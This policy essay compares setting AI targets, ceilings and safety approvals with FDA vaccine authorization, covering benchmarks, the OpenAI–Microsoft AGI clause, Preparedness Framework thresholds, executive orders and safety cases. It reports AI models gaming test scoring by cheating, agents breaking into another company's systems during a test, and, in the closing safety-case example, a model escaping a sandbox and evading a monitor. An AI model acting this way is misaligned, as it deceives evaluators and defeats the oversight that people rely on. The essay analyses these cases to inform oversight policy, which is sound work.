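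The public might not notice even a successful AIR-10. The study suggests that the government could fail to act in time because the threshold lacks attention-grabbing features, which was hardly a risk with an atomic explosion or a Moon landing.

On average, the workshop's eleven participants gave a government-led project a 34% chance of building the first AIR-10, assuming that someone in the United States built it by 2035, with an average 90% interval of 11% to 61%. Laye writes that the exercise confirmed that a new Manhattan Project was not feasible, but a one-in-three chance doesn't support that. He was also certain that his own program would produce AIR-10 within a year, which nobody can check because the government never adopted the program.

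Private companies may reach the target without a prize. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan et al., 2026) discusses a letter that more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed in July 2026. One claim it draws from the letter is that these companies are close to fully automating AI research. If so, a government that offered billions for AIR-10 might pay for something that was about to happen anyway.

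### A contract that depended on AGI

Microsoft and OpenAI wrote AGI into a contract. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and received rights to use only its pre-AGI technology. The limit was supposed to keep any single company from controlling AGI commercially. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) describes how the two companies changed the arrangement over the next seven years.

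OpenAI's charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Lawyers could argue over almost every part of that definition, including which work counts and how much of it is "most". According to Fortune (2024), OpenAI said its own nonprofit board would decide when the company had attained AGI, so one party to the deal could make the decision that cut off the other.

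In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that, under an unpublished 2023 agreement between the companies, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes this profit threshold as an addition to the requirement that AI outperform people at most commercially valuable work.

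A profit figure is a less clear trigger than it looks, because the reported wording was about the *ability* to generate profits. An accountant can check profits already earned, but judging that ability requires a forecast. Profit is also a poor measure of intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the iPhone generates billions without being generally intelligent. And the threshold was far off, since OpenAI was losing money at the time and did not expect an annual profit until 2029.

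The vagueness led to a dispute when OpenAI and Microsoft renegotiated. OODA Loop's *OpenAI, Microsoft Rift Hinges on How Smart AI Can Get* described bitter talks in which Microsoft fought to stop OpenAI from limiting Microsoft's access to future technology once OpenAI reached AGI.

In October 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft and OpenAI also made less depend on the panel's decision, because Microsoft would now keep its rights to models and products through 2032 even after AGI. But TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* reported that OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft only until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until verification or 2030, whichever came first.

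The panel arrangement lasted six months. Under an amended agreement that Microsoft announced in April 2026, OpenAI's payments continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft's license runs through 2032 and is no longer exclusive. Willison infers that the AGI clause is no longer in effect. The announcement doesn't mention AGI, but the new payment terms strongly support that inference.

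Microsoft and OpenAI had excellent lawyers and knew the technology better than any procurement office. They tried a definition in words, a profit threshold and an expert panel, then replaced them with dates and a cap. This is the best available evidence that AGI is a bad contract term, but it isn't conclusive. Nobody ever triggered the clause, so we don't know how the panel would have performed. Microsoft said the change was for simplicity and predictability, and the companies were negotiating other terms at the same time, such as OpenAI's freedom to sell through other cloud providers.

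A government purchase would create the same conflict of interest that OpenAI and Microsoft had, where OpenAI stood to gain from a finding of AGI and Microsoft stood to lose. The government would have to pay the developer if AGI were found.

### Benchmarks as endpoints

AI researchers already have hundreds of benchmarks, each a set of problems with a rule for scoring the answers numerically. A benchmark resembles a trial endpoint because people can agree on the problems and the scoring rule before they test a model. Three well-known benchmarks show what might happen if money depended on the scores.

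FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems from the research organization Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. When Epoch launched the tier in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that it could no longer distinguish between the best models. QbitAI reported both scores in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). If a government had offered a prize at the launch for a score of 90%, it might have expected to wait many years. It would have paid after about 14 months for a result that companies reached without a prize.

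The problems also changed. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes a corrected edition, released in June 2026 after Epoch found errors in 42% of the problems across all tiers. Tier 4 went from 50 problems to 43. A contract signed in 2025 would have needed a rule for which edition counted and a way to handle earlier scores that included faulty problems.

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an AI can work out how unfamiliar, game-like environments operate. People can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. It scored 99.9% with another harness that used OpenAI's features for managing what information the model retains during a long task.

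A contract that paid at 90% would have paid under one setup and not the other. Both scores are legitimate. The foundation treats the lower one as the fair comparison between companies, but a government that planned to use the model with OpenAI's software might care more about the higher one. The parties can solve this by specifying the harness before the test, but they would have to know in advance that the choice could change the score by 37 percentage points.

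Errors in the scoring are harder to anticipate. In SWE-bench Verified, models try to fix real software faults in 500 problems, and automated tests check the repairs. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. It found that the tests for at least 59.4% of them, about 82, rejected correct solutions, and that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. If the tests for those 82 problems rejected every correct solution, the highest score a model could legitimately earn would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. A contract that paid for a score of 90% would then have rewarded only a model that had memorized the expected answers or got around the tests. OpenAI has also found faults in SWE-bench Pro, a harder coding benchmark, so a buyer can't assume that a newer test is sound.

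OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing faults in tests that it had used to advertise its models. But a company with a payment at stake would have a strong incentive to look for faults in a test only after failing it.

### A contract that pays at 24 hours

A buyer can't learn much about how well a model does useful work from its percentage score on a set of puzzles. METR, a research organization that tests how much AI systems can do on their own, uses a more practical unit called the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

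Suppose the government promised $1 billion for the first model with a time horizon of 24 hours. In June 2026 METR published three values for the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. The values differed in how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated. OpenAI would get nothing under the first value and the full $1 billion under either of the others. METR doesn't consider any of the three robust.

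A model cheats when it gets the scoring program to record a success without doing the task as intended, for instance by finding the expected answer. The result depends on the scoring rule. In an invented example, a model attempts a 24-hour task 20 times, completes it as intended 8 times, cheats 6 times and fails 6 times.

| How the referee counts cheating | Success rate | At least half? |
|---|---|---|
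| As failure | 8 of 20, or 40% | No |
| Leaves those attempts out | 8 of 14, or 57% | Yes |
| As success | 14 of 20, or 70% | Yes |

The government probably should insist on the first rule, but someone would still have to read the records of every attempt and decide which ones involved cheating. A clever shortcut can be hard to tell from a dishonest one, and a company would have a strong financial incentive to see a doubtful one as clever.

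METR's values for this model range from 11.3 to 270 hours depending on the scoring rule, a factor of about 24, or 4.6 doublings. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) estimates that time horizons double roughly every four months. At that rate, the gap equals about a year and a half of progress. Any threshold within that range would have led to a dispute over this model, so moving it a little wouldn't have helped.

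The 24-hour threshold is also above the range that METR considers reliable. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, 2026) reports that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with METR's current tasks, because too few of them are long. A model that reached the threshold would still fail half of its day-long tasks, so it may be less capable than the government expected.

Pfizer's trial was far less sensitive to how researchers counted cases. With 162 cases in the placebo group, efficacy would have fallen below 50% only if the vaccine group had had at least 82 cases instead of 8. Researchers would have had to miss at least 74 cases among vaccinated people and none in the placebo group. Because the trial was blinded, it is hard to see how anyone could have biased the count that much. The large effect also helped. If efficacy had been 52%, a small change to the case definition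 might have determined whether the vaccine passed. AI models can also sometimes raise their scores by exploiting how a test is scored, a problem vaccine trials don't have.

### What a checkable target would cost

A contract may still be able to set a target for AI. The best reply to the argument is that test designers know about these problems and can reduce them by keeping the questions secret, paying for results outside the laboratory, or asking independent judges to decide.

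Sealed tests would prevent companies from training on the questions, and they are affordable, at least at first. To measure a 24-hour horizon properly, a referee would want tasks much longer than 24 hours and a record of how long people take to do them. If three skilled people each tried 50 new tasks of 100 hours, the work would take 15,000 hours and cost $3 million at an assumed $200 an hour. But if horizons keep doubling every four months, the tasks would need to be eight times as long after a year, and the test would cost $24 million. Each task would take a person about five months of full-time work, so preparing the test could take longer than building the next model.

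Keeping an AI test secret also makes it harder for the public to trust. The FDA could publish its whole standard because knowing it wouldn't help a company get an ineffective vaccine through the trial. With a secret AI test, outsiders couldn't check the quality of the questions until the evaluator had used them. The evaluator would also need to run the model on computers that the company couldn't monitor, or the questions would no longer be secret after the first attempt.

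Real-world results, such as $100 billion in profit, are harder to fake than test scores because a model can't achieve them by memorizing answers. The main drawback is delay. The developer has to finance its work until the results appear, and it will ask for more money in return. It is also hard to tell how much of a result is due to the AI. A company might become profitable because it has few competitors, and an industry that adopts AI might grow because the economy does. Narrower outcomes are easier to attribute to the AI, but a narrow outcome doesn't test general intelligence.

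Judges can handle cases that the people writing the rules didn't foresee. The FDA relied on judgment when it set the 50% threshold and when it asked outside advisers to review the data, so a target doesn't have to be mechanical to be usable. But a company needs to be confident that the judges will recognize success when they see it. The formula for the smallest acceptable prize shows how much that confidence is worth. Suppose a company must spend $10 billion and has a 50% chance of building the system. If a reliable referee will certify the result, the company needs a prize of $20 billion. If it thinks a panel would recognize a genuine success only 80% of the time, its chance of payment falls to 40%, and it needs $25 billion. The doubt adds $5 billion to the prize, far more than a better test would cost.

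The government would need its own staff who could understand the evidence. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which a leading American company asked for federal support after crossing a performance threshold that it claimed was AGI. Participants emphasized that the government would have to build the capacity to understand frontier developments. Such staff would be expensive because AI companies want to hire the same people, but without them officials would depend on a company's own account of its technology.

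With enough money and care, a government could probably make AIR-10 or a revised ten-domain score checkable, and Congress could choose one by law. However, neither step would produce the kind of agreement that existed for vaccines. Experts argued in 2020 over whether a vaccine should prevent 50% or 70% of cases, but they were arguing about the same quantity, whereas the AI targets measure different things. A system could speed up research tenfold without being able to hear, and one that matched an educated adult in all ten domains might never earn its investors $100 billion.

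## No agreed ceiling: when an AI program would be finished

Even if Congress chose one of these targets, reaching it might not end the program. A government that wanted AIR-10 to stay ahead of China would still want to stay ahead after a company delivered it, and the new system would make its successor easier to build. A crash program therefore needs a rule for when to stop as well as a test for success.

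### When the next step is no longer worth taking

An epidemic shrinks once each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. Suppose each would infect R others in a population without immunity, and a vaccine blocks a share E of infections. The share of people who need the vaccine is then:

Share = (1 − 1/R) ÷ E

If R is 2.5 and the vaccine blocks 95% of infections, about 63% of people need it to end the epidemic. With a vaccine that just met the FDA's 50% threshold, the figure is 120%, so vaccination alone could not have ended the epidemic. The formula assumes that people mix evenly and that protection lasts. Covid did not follow it exactly, because new variants spread faster and partly escaped the vaccines. But each extra dose became less valuable as more people gained protection, and the government could close the emergency program while the virus was still circulating.

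With AI, each step may look more attractive than the last. Suppose a company needs 12 months to develop a model, and each model cuts the development time of the next by 20%. The fourth would take about six months. An official who thought the first model was worth a year's work would approve the fourth more readily, as long as it was worth more than about half as much as the first. Officials could approve every step this way without deciding how far the program should go.

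Progress may not speed up like this. Fist and colleagues point out that even fully automated research might only continue the current trend if computing power is short or research brings diminishing returns. Anthropic's measurements suggest that progress sped up with its recent Mythos models, but Epoch AI's independent measurements showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026. Still, steady progress has no obvious last step either.

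A government can always end its own spending by setting a date or a budget, much as Microsoft and OpenAI replaced their AGI clause with dates and a cap. That would finish the program but not settle how capable AI should become, because the companies could carry on with private money.

### Staying ahead

The Super Intelligence Force can never complete its goal of keeping the United States in the lead, because the country could still lose the lead later. According to The Business Times' *US task force to report on AI risks and government oversight*, Trump said on September 29 that the country already had a very big lead and would keep it. If he was right, the United States had achieved the goal before the Force existed.

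Suppose American models are eight months ahead of a rival's and both sides improve at the same speed. If American developers stop, they lose their lead in eight months. If they continue, they are still eight months ahead a year later and face the same choice. Spending more might widen the lead, but no particular lead would complete the program. Two governments that each aim to be ahead can't both succeed, so at least one always has a reason to go faster.

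Apollo was also a race, but Kennedy defined its goal as landing astronauts on the Moon and returning them. Once the United States had done that, nothing the Soviet Union did later could undo the result. A government could do the same for AI by naming the system it wants to have first. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who leads the Force, argues for staying ahead in terms that almost require naming such a system. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar* quotes him as saying that "the risk of not being first is high" and that being first would help the country deal with threats from its adversaries. But he did not say what the country should be first to build, so his argument does not set a finish line.

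*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Force adopted its charter on October 15, 2026, so its recommendations are due around February 12, 2027. At that first meeting, the Force commissioned a risk report from the President's science advisers and discussed no new laws or rules. The 120-day period is flexible, since officials can extend the Force or move its functions to an agency.

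Its early work has mostly concerned what companies should do after something goes wrong. It put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a way for AI companies to report breaches and other incidents (Hoefer, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, 2026). Clayton wants the government to stay informed without "holding people back" (MeriTalk, *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'*, 2026). On December 3, officials met companies that had signed the White House accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the dates they set for audits and internal controls, but none of those dates is tied to a level of ability at which a company would stop.

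### OpenAI's Critical level and Astra

The safety policies that AI companies write for themselves come closest to setting a ceiling. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels, High and Critical, for each of three kinds of dangerous ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. At the High level, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model. At the Critical level, it must also have them during development, and must "halt further development" until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate.

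A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can do either of two things. The first is to find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected, important systems and write working attacks on them without human help. The second is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI's own leaders, recommends what to do. Senior management accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

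GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at this level.

| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| April 15, 2025 | Updated the framework, including the instruction to halt at the Critical level |
| August 7, 2026 | Announced that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, and paused internal work on it that did not meet stricter security rules |
| August 18 | Disclosed a two-week pause in some training, with its largest planned run still on hold |
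| August 28 | Restarted the large run under new security requirements |
| September 1 | Declared Astra Critical and judged its safeguards good enough for release |

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the evidence for the September decision. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen those flaws in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra far outperformed the previous model on that test and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led tests, it broke out of a hardened browser's protections and took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

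None of these results has a pass mark. The threshold refers to "many" systems, but the published expert tests involve one browser and one operating system. OpenAI reached its conclusion from the evidence as a whole. This approach is reasonable and more cautious than waiting for proof, but another company could have looked at the same results and decided that its model was still below the threshold.

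*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, had pointed out that OpenAI also hadn't yet specified what it would do about Critical abilities. OpenAI then worked out much of its response in the weeks when it needed one, as if Pfizer had decided how many side effects were acceptable while its trial was under way. By the time OpenAI formally declared Astra Critical, it had already judged the safeguards sufficient, so the declaration did not lead to a new halt.

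The Critical threshold had some effect. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required OpenAI to slow development until it had the right safeguards. OpenAI also limited Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers at first. But it kept building, and by November it had released GPT-6.2 Astra, according to the newsletter writer Zvi in *AI #195*. The threshold set a condition for continuing, and OpenAI itself decided whether it had met that condition.

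### Limits on automated research

OpenAI's framework has another Critical level, for AI that improves AI. A model reaches it by being a superhuman research scientist, or by helping to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 (four weeks, for example), "sustainably for several months". OpenAI's own people make the decision, and the company must again halt until it has specified safeguards.

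*OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that OpenAI's threshold would take effect too late. At five times the 2024 pace, seven months would bring 35 months of progress before anyone had to stop. The critique attributes a threshold of twice the 2024 pace to Anthropic, and at that pace the same seven months would bring 14 months of progress. It also objects that OpenAI has not defined a generation of improvement and that no outside evaluator checks this category.

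Its alternative is to halt when an independent body finds that a model's time horizon has passed two months. This would be simpler and more independent, but nobody can measure a time horizon that long yet. METR considers its current measurements unreliable beyond 16 hours, and two months is about 320 working hours, 20 times as long.

Fist and colleagues want the government to prepare thresholds before anyone needs them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office in the Commerce Department, would write them after consulting AI companies, chipmakers and outside evaluators. Their examples of possible measures include how fast models improve and whether an AI has found an efficient way to break a widely used encryption system, but they don't propose actual values.

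Crossing one of Fist and colleagues' thresholds would lead officials to consider moving researchers and computing power away from the riskiest automated research and toward safety work or wider use of existing AI, but it would not automatically stop anything. Fist and colleagues believe only elected political leaders have the legitimacy and power to coordinate such a shift. They say research could still advance much faster than it does today, so their plan would limit speed more than ability.

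California may go further. On November 18, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom published expert recommendations that would let the state cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its own successor without human input. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reported that the state could also order an emergency shutdown. However, CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* describes the recommendations as a blueprint for legislation, and its summary gives no level for the cap. One recommendation would make companies disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, which the state would probably need to know before choosing a level.

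### Stopping without an agreed rule

In their July 2026 letter, the employees asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They asked for the ability to slow down but did not say when anyone should. Fist and colleagues, who are sympathetic, call "pacing" vague and note that the request could cover many policies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for coordination on the pace of development in a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

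OpenAI had meanwhile paused some of its own work for two weeks after an incident in July in which its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during a test. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company used the time to strengthen its research systems and extend its monitoring. Each part of the work resumed once it met the new requirements. Monitoring alone used computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models needed to run.

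The framework explains part of this slowdown, because OpenAI had committed to safeguards for Critical models. But no published rule had called for a two-week pause after a break-in or specified what evidence would end it. OpenAI concluded that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". Anthropic also paused some of its work that summer. Neither company was following a stopping rule that the industry or the government had agreed on in advance.

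These pauses show that a leading company can stop expensive work at short notice. They are weaker evidence about whether companies would stop for longer, because two weeks is short compared with the months between major models, and each company could decide for itself when to resume.

### The case against a ceiling

Opponents argue that rivals would keep going. If the United States stopped at some level and China did not, China would pass that level, and the United States would face the same dangers with less ability to respond. This is essentially Clayton's argument. Fist and colleagues accept part of it and warn that limits enforced only at home could put American companies at a disadvantage.

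An international agreement would answer the objection if each side could check the other. Inspectors could rerun a random sample of a data center's work and see whether it matches what the operator declared. Suppose they rerun 1% of jobs and always recognize a forbidden one. A project that needs 300 forbidden jobs would escape detection with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. But the inspectors would first have to know about the data center, and the technology is immature. By one optimistic count that Fist and colleagues cite, barely 50 people in the world work on verifying how others use AI computing.

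A ceiling could also do a lot of harm. More capable AI might bring faster economic growth and new cures, and people who would have benefited would lose out during any delay. Suppose, with invented figures, that a one-year delay costs $500 billion in lost benefits and might prevent a $10 trillion catastrophe. On money alone, the delay is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of catastrophe by more than 5 percentage points. It should therefore be opposed by someone who expects a one-point reduction but supported by someone who expects ten, and there is little data to settle which estimate is right.

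Finally, officials might set the ceiling too high or too low. The dispute over OpenAI's self-improvement threshold is about whether it is too high. A ceiling that is too low would block useful systems and might discredit the idea of having one. Fist and colleagues suggest that concrete thresholds could still make agreement easier, because people who doubt that AI research will ever accelerate sharply would give up little by accepting a limit they expect nobody to reach. That reasoning works for a high threshold, but not for one that current models are about to cross.

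### Putting a ceiling in a contract

A contract could include a ceiling. The government could pay for development up to a stated level and require the company to stop there until a referee allowed more. The referee would need to test often, because a company learns what a model can do only after at least partly training it. If time horizons double every four months, as Anthropic estimates, a model just under the limit could reach nearly twice the limit four months later. To avoid overshooting, the contract would have to trigger a stop at half the true ceiling if tests were four months apart, or at about 84% of it if they were monthly. Sudden jumps in ability would call for a larger margin.

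The ceiling is harder to apply to work that the government doesn't fund. A company that expected to lose $40 billion in profits by stopping would not accept a limit on all its research in return for a $5 billion contract. A limit on the government's project alone would leave the company free to build the more powerful model with its own money, and companies that didn't sign would have no limit at all. The government can threaten to stop buying from a company, and the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs agencies to end contracts with certain companies as far as the law allows. That threat is weak against a company with plenty of other customers. A law like the one California is considering would cover every company under its jurisdiction, without the government having to pay for their consent.

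A ceiling constrains a product's design less than a target does. The FDA's safety requirements ruled out some vaccines without specifying which technology companies had to use, and a narrow AI ceiling could work the same way. Fist and colleagues cite research in which developers removed a tiny fraction of a model's training data, which left it weak in one dangerous field, such as making viruses more harmful, with no loss of unrelated abilities. A government could forbid that one ability and leave the rest of the design to the company.

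Cybersecurity is probably harder to separate, because finding and repairing software flaws takes many of the same skills as attacking software. OpenAI restricted who could use Astra's advanced cyber abilities and did not try to build a model without them. A government ban on the abilities themselves might also hold back ordinary programming. A ceiling on automated research would affect even more, since it would limit how companies make every later model. If officials directed the freed researchers and computing power toward safety work or new applications, as Fist and colleagues suggest, they would help choose what companies built next.

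## No agreed safety standard: what would replace the regulator's approval

A safety standard sets the maximum acceptable risk from a model, whatever its abilities. The FDA set a similar limit for vaccines and had the authority to enforce it. US law did not require OpenAI to get anyone else's approval of Astra's safeguards before releasing it.

### What an approval consists of

FDA approval combines a stated balance of benefit and risk, a list of required evidence, an independent referee and the legal power to refuse.

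Regulators weigh a product's benefits against its harms for a particular use. After use of Janssen's vaccine was paused in April 2021 over rare blood clots, federal advisers estimated that giving a million doses to women aged 18 to 49 would prevent about 300 Covid hospitalizations and cause about seven of the clots. People could disagree about whether the benefit justified the risk, but they had estimates of both. Vaccination resumed ten days after the pause began, with a warning.

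The FDA's 2020 guidance listed the evidence a vaccine would need, and the agency itself judged whether a vaccine met that standard. It can refuse a vaccine because the law forbids companies to distribute one that the FDA has neither licensed nor authorized. Its authority starts well before approval. A company must file its plans and normally wait 30 days before first testing a vaccine on people, and the FDA can halt a trial already under way.

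### The plan for an "FDA for AI"

The White House briefly considered something similar for AI. On May 6, 2026, Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, described a possible executive order that would let companies release future models only after the models had been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug". Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) linked the idea to worries about Mythos, an Anthropic model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Hassett's wording was stricter than the FDA's practice, which is to require evidence that a drug's benefits outweigh its risks, not proof that it is safe.

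The administration soon distanced itself from compulsory review, according to E&E News' *Trump’s big AI order could land as soon as Thursday*. The White House invited executives to a signing ceremony on May 21, but Trump called it off that day because he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order, as Görgen (2026) recounts in *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*. He signed a milder version on June 2. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reported that under an earlier draft the government would have asked for 90 days of access to advanced models before their release, and that the final order reduced this to about a month.

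### What the federal government can do now

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs agencies to develop a classified process for measuring how good a model is at cyberattack and cyberdefense. The director of the National Security Agency uses this process to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Under section 3(c), that part of the order does not authorize compulsory licensing or advance clearance for new models. Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that this is the most important clause in the order and that it rules out an FDA for AI.

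The order therefore provides some evidence and a possible referee, but no way to weigh benefits against risks. A model's score shows whether it is capable enough to deserve attention, but not how much danger would be too much or what benefits might justify that danger. The process also covers only cyber abilities, and outsiders can't check a decision that rests on classified tests.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) further warns that major developers could decline to take part, that officials could define covered models too narrowly, and that 30 days might be too short to find the risks. The order also relies on existing budgets.

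The Center for AI Standards and Innovation does much of the government's civilian testing. Its parent agency had earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after release. California Insider's *Trump Signs Order Seeking Voluntary Review of Top AI Models* describes similar partnerships with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that people in the industry doubt the center has the expertise and money to examine the most complex models. Some of them may have an interest in that view, since their companies want to set up their own standards body.

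The federal government can still stop a model. The Congressional Research Service mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. The order amounted to a refusal of approval, but the Service cites no published test that the model had failed. Pfizer, by contrast, knew months in advance what result would get its vaccine authorized. An AI company can't plan for such an order, and the public can't tell whether officials should have stopped other models too.

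### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the accord's four layers of protection. Each company should have internal controls on its models, an internal team to check them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of its board to oversee everything. The controls should cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems.

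The outside auditor comes closest to an independent judge, but its task is narrow. According to the text reprinted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, the auditor assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended". If a company intends to monitor a tenth of what its AI agents do, and does so, the auditor can give it a clean report even though the other nine tenths go unmonitored. A drug inspector with the same task could confirm that a factory followed its manufacturing process without checking whether the medicine worked.

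Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the agreement doesn't create a common, government-appointed auditor or prescribe a single method of testing. It isn't legally enforceable, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Trump called it morally binding. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards and accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the commitments into law.

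Google, OpenAI and Anthropic may move faster. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September that they planned a Standards Authority for Frontier AI without government oversight. 李 explains in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that the White House had drafted an order for a public-private regulator, but the effort stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it. Officials then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first. The new body would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents and accredit auditors. At first, it would probably leave out Meta and many developers of open models.

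Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed a body with US government backing, and compared it to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which polices American stockbrokers. That authority can bar a broker from the business because the law requires brokerage firms to join a body of this kind. A purely private AI authority would lack this power, because membership would be voluntary and a company that disagreed with it could leave and release its model.

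### State and European rules

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a document matching its practices to that act and to the European Union's code of practice. These rules make it easier to catch a company breaking its promises, but the company still decides what those promises are.

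Illinois has added a law on audits, but a developer can still release its product after an unfavorable audit report unless the law also forbids it. Two California bills deal with who does the checking. SB 813, as first introduced in 2025, would have let the state designate private organizations to certify AI developers and given certified developers some protection in lawsuits. This would have encouraged certification without requiring it. AB 1405, from the same year, proposed a state register of AI auditors and rules for their conduct. It would make auditors more trustworthy but wouldn't set an acceptable level of risk.

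The European Union has the strongest powers. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model, demand changes, restrict it or order its withdrawal from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But developers don't need the Commission's approval before releasing a model. Under the code of practice, they also write their own criteria for acceptable risk, though the Commission can challenge them.

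| Arrangement | Balance of benefit and risk | Evidence | Referee | Power to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA authorization of vaccines | Benefits must outweigh risks for a stated use | Large trial with published thresholds | The FDA | Yes, before public use |
| Executive Order 14409 | None | Classified cyber tests of models that companies volunteer | The National Security Agency, on whether a model is covered | None in the order |
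| White House accord | None | Each company's own controls | An outside auditor for each company | None |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Developers propose their own criteria | Risk assessments and reports | The European Commission | Yes, but without approval in advance |

Courts could also refuse to let a company proceed. Florida's attorney general has asked for an emergency order to halt the development of ChatGPT until OpenAI has safeguards approved by a third party, according to Zvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. A judge has more power than any auditor to stop a company, but would have to decide without an agreed technical standard.

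### How a safety case works

Some industries use safety cases for complicated products. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The developer makes the argument and supplies the evidence, and a reviewer looks for weak points, so the regulator doesn't have to list every test in advance.

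On September 28, 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and a grading program rewards the results. OpenAI thinks the documents would ideally be full safety cases.

An invented example shows how the argument fits together. The main claim is that a model won't reach any outside computer during a training run. Three claims support it:

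1. The sandbox, a sealed computing environment, will contain the model.
2. If the model gets out, a monitor will notice.
3. If the monitor raises an alert, someone will stop the run in time.

Suppose tests suggest that each safeguard fails one time in 100. If the failures are independent, all three fail together only once in a million attempts. A good reviewer would question whether they are independent. A model skilled enough to escape the sandbox might also evade the monitor half the time. When it does, nobody gets an alert, so the third safeguard fails too. The chance of an unstopped escape is then 0.01 × 0.5, or 1 in 200, which is 5,000 times the first estimate, even though the test results for each safeguard are the same.

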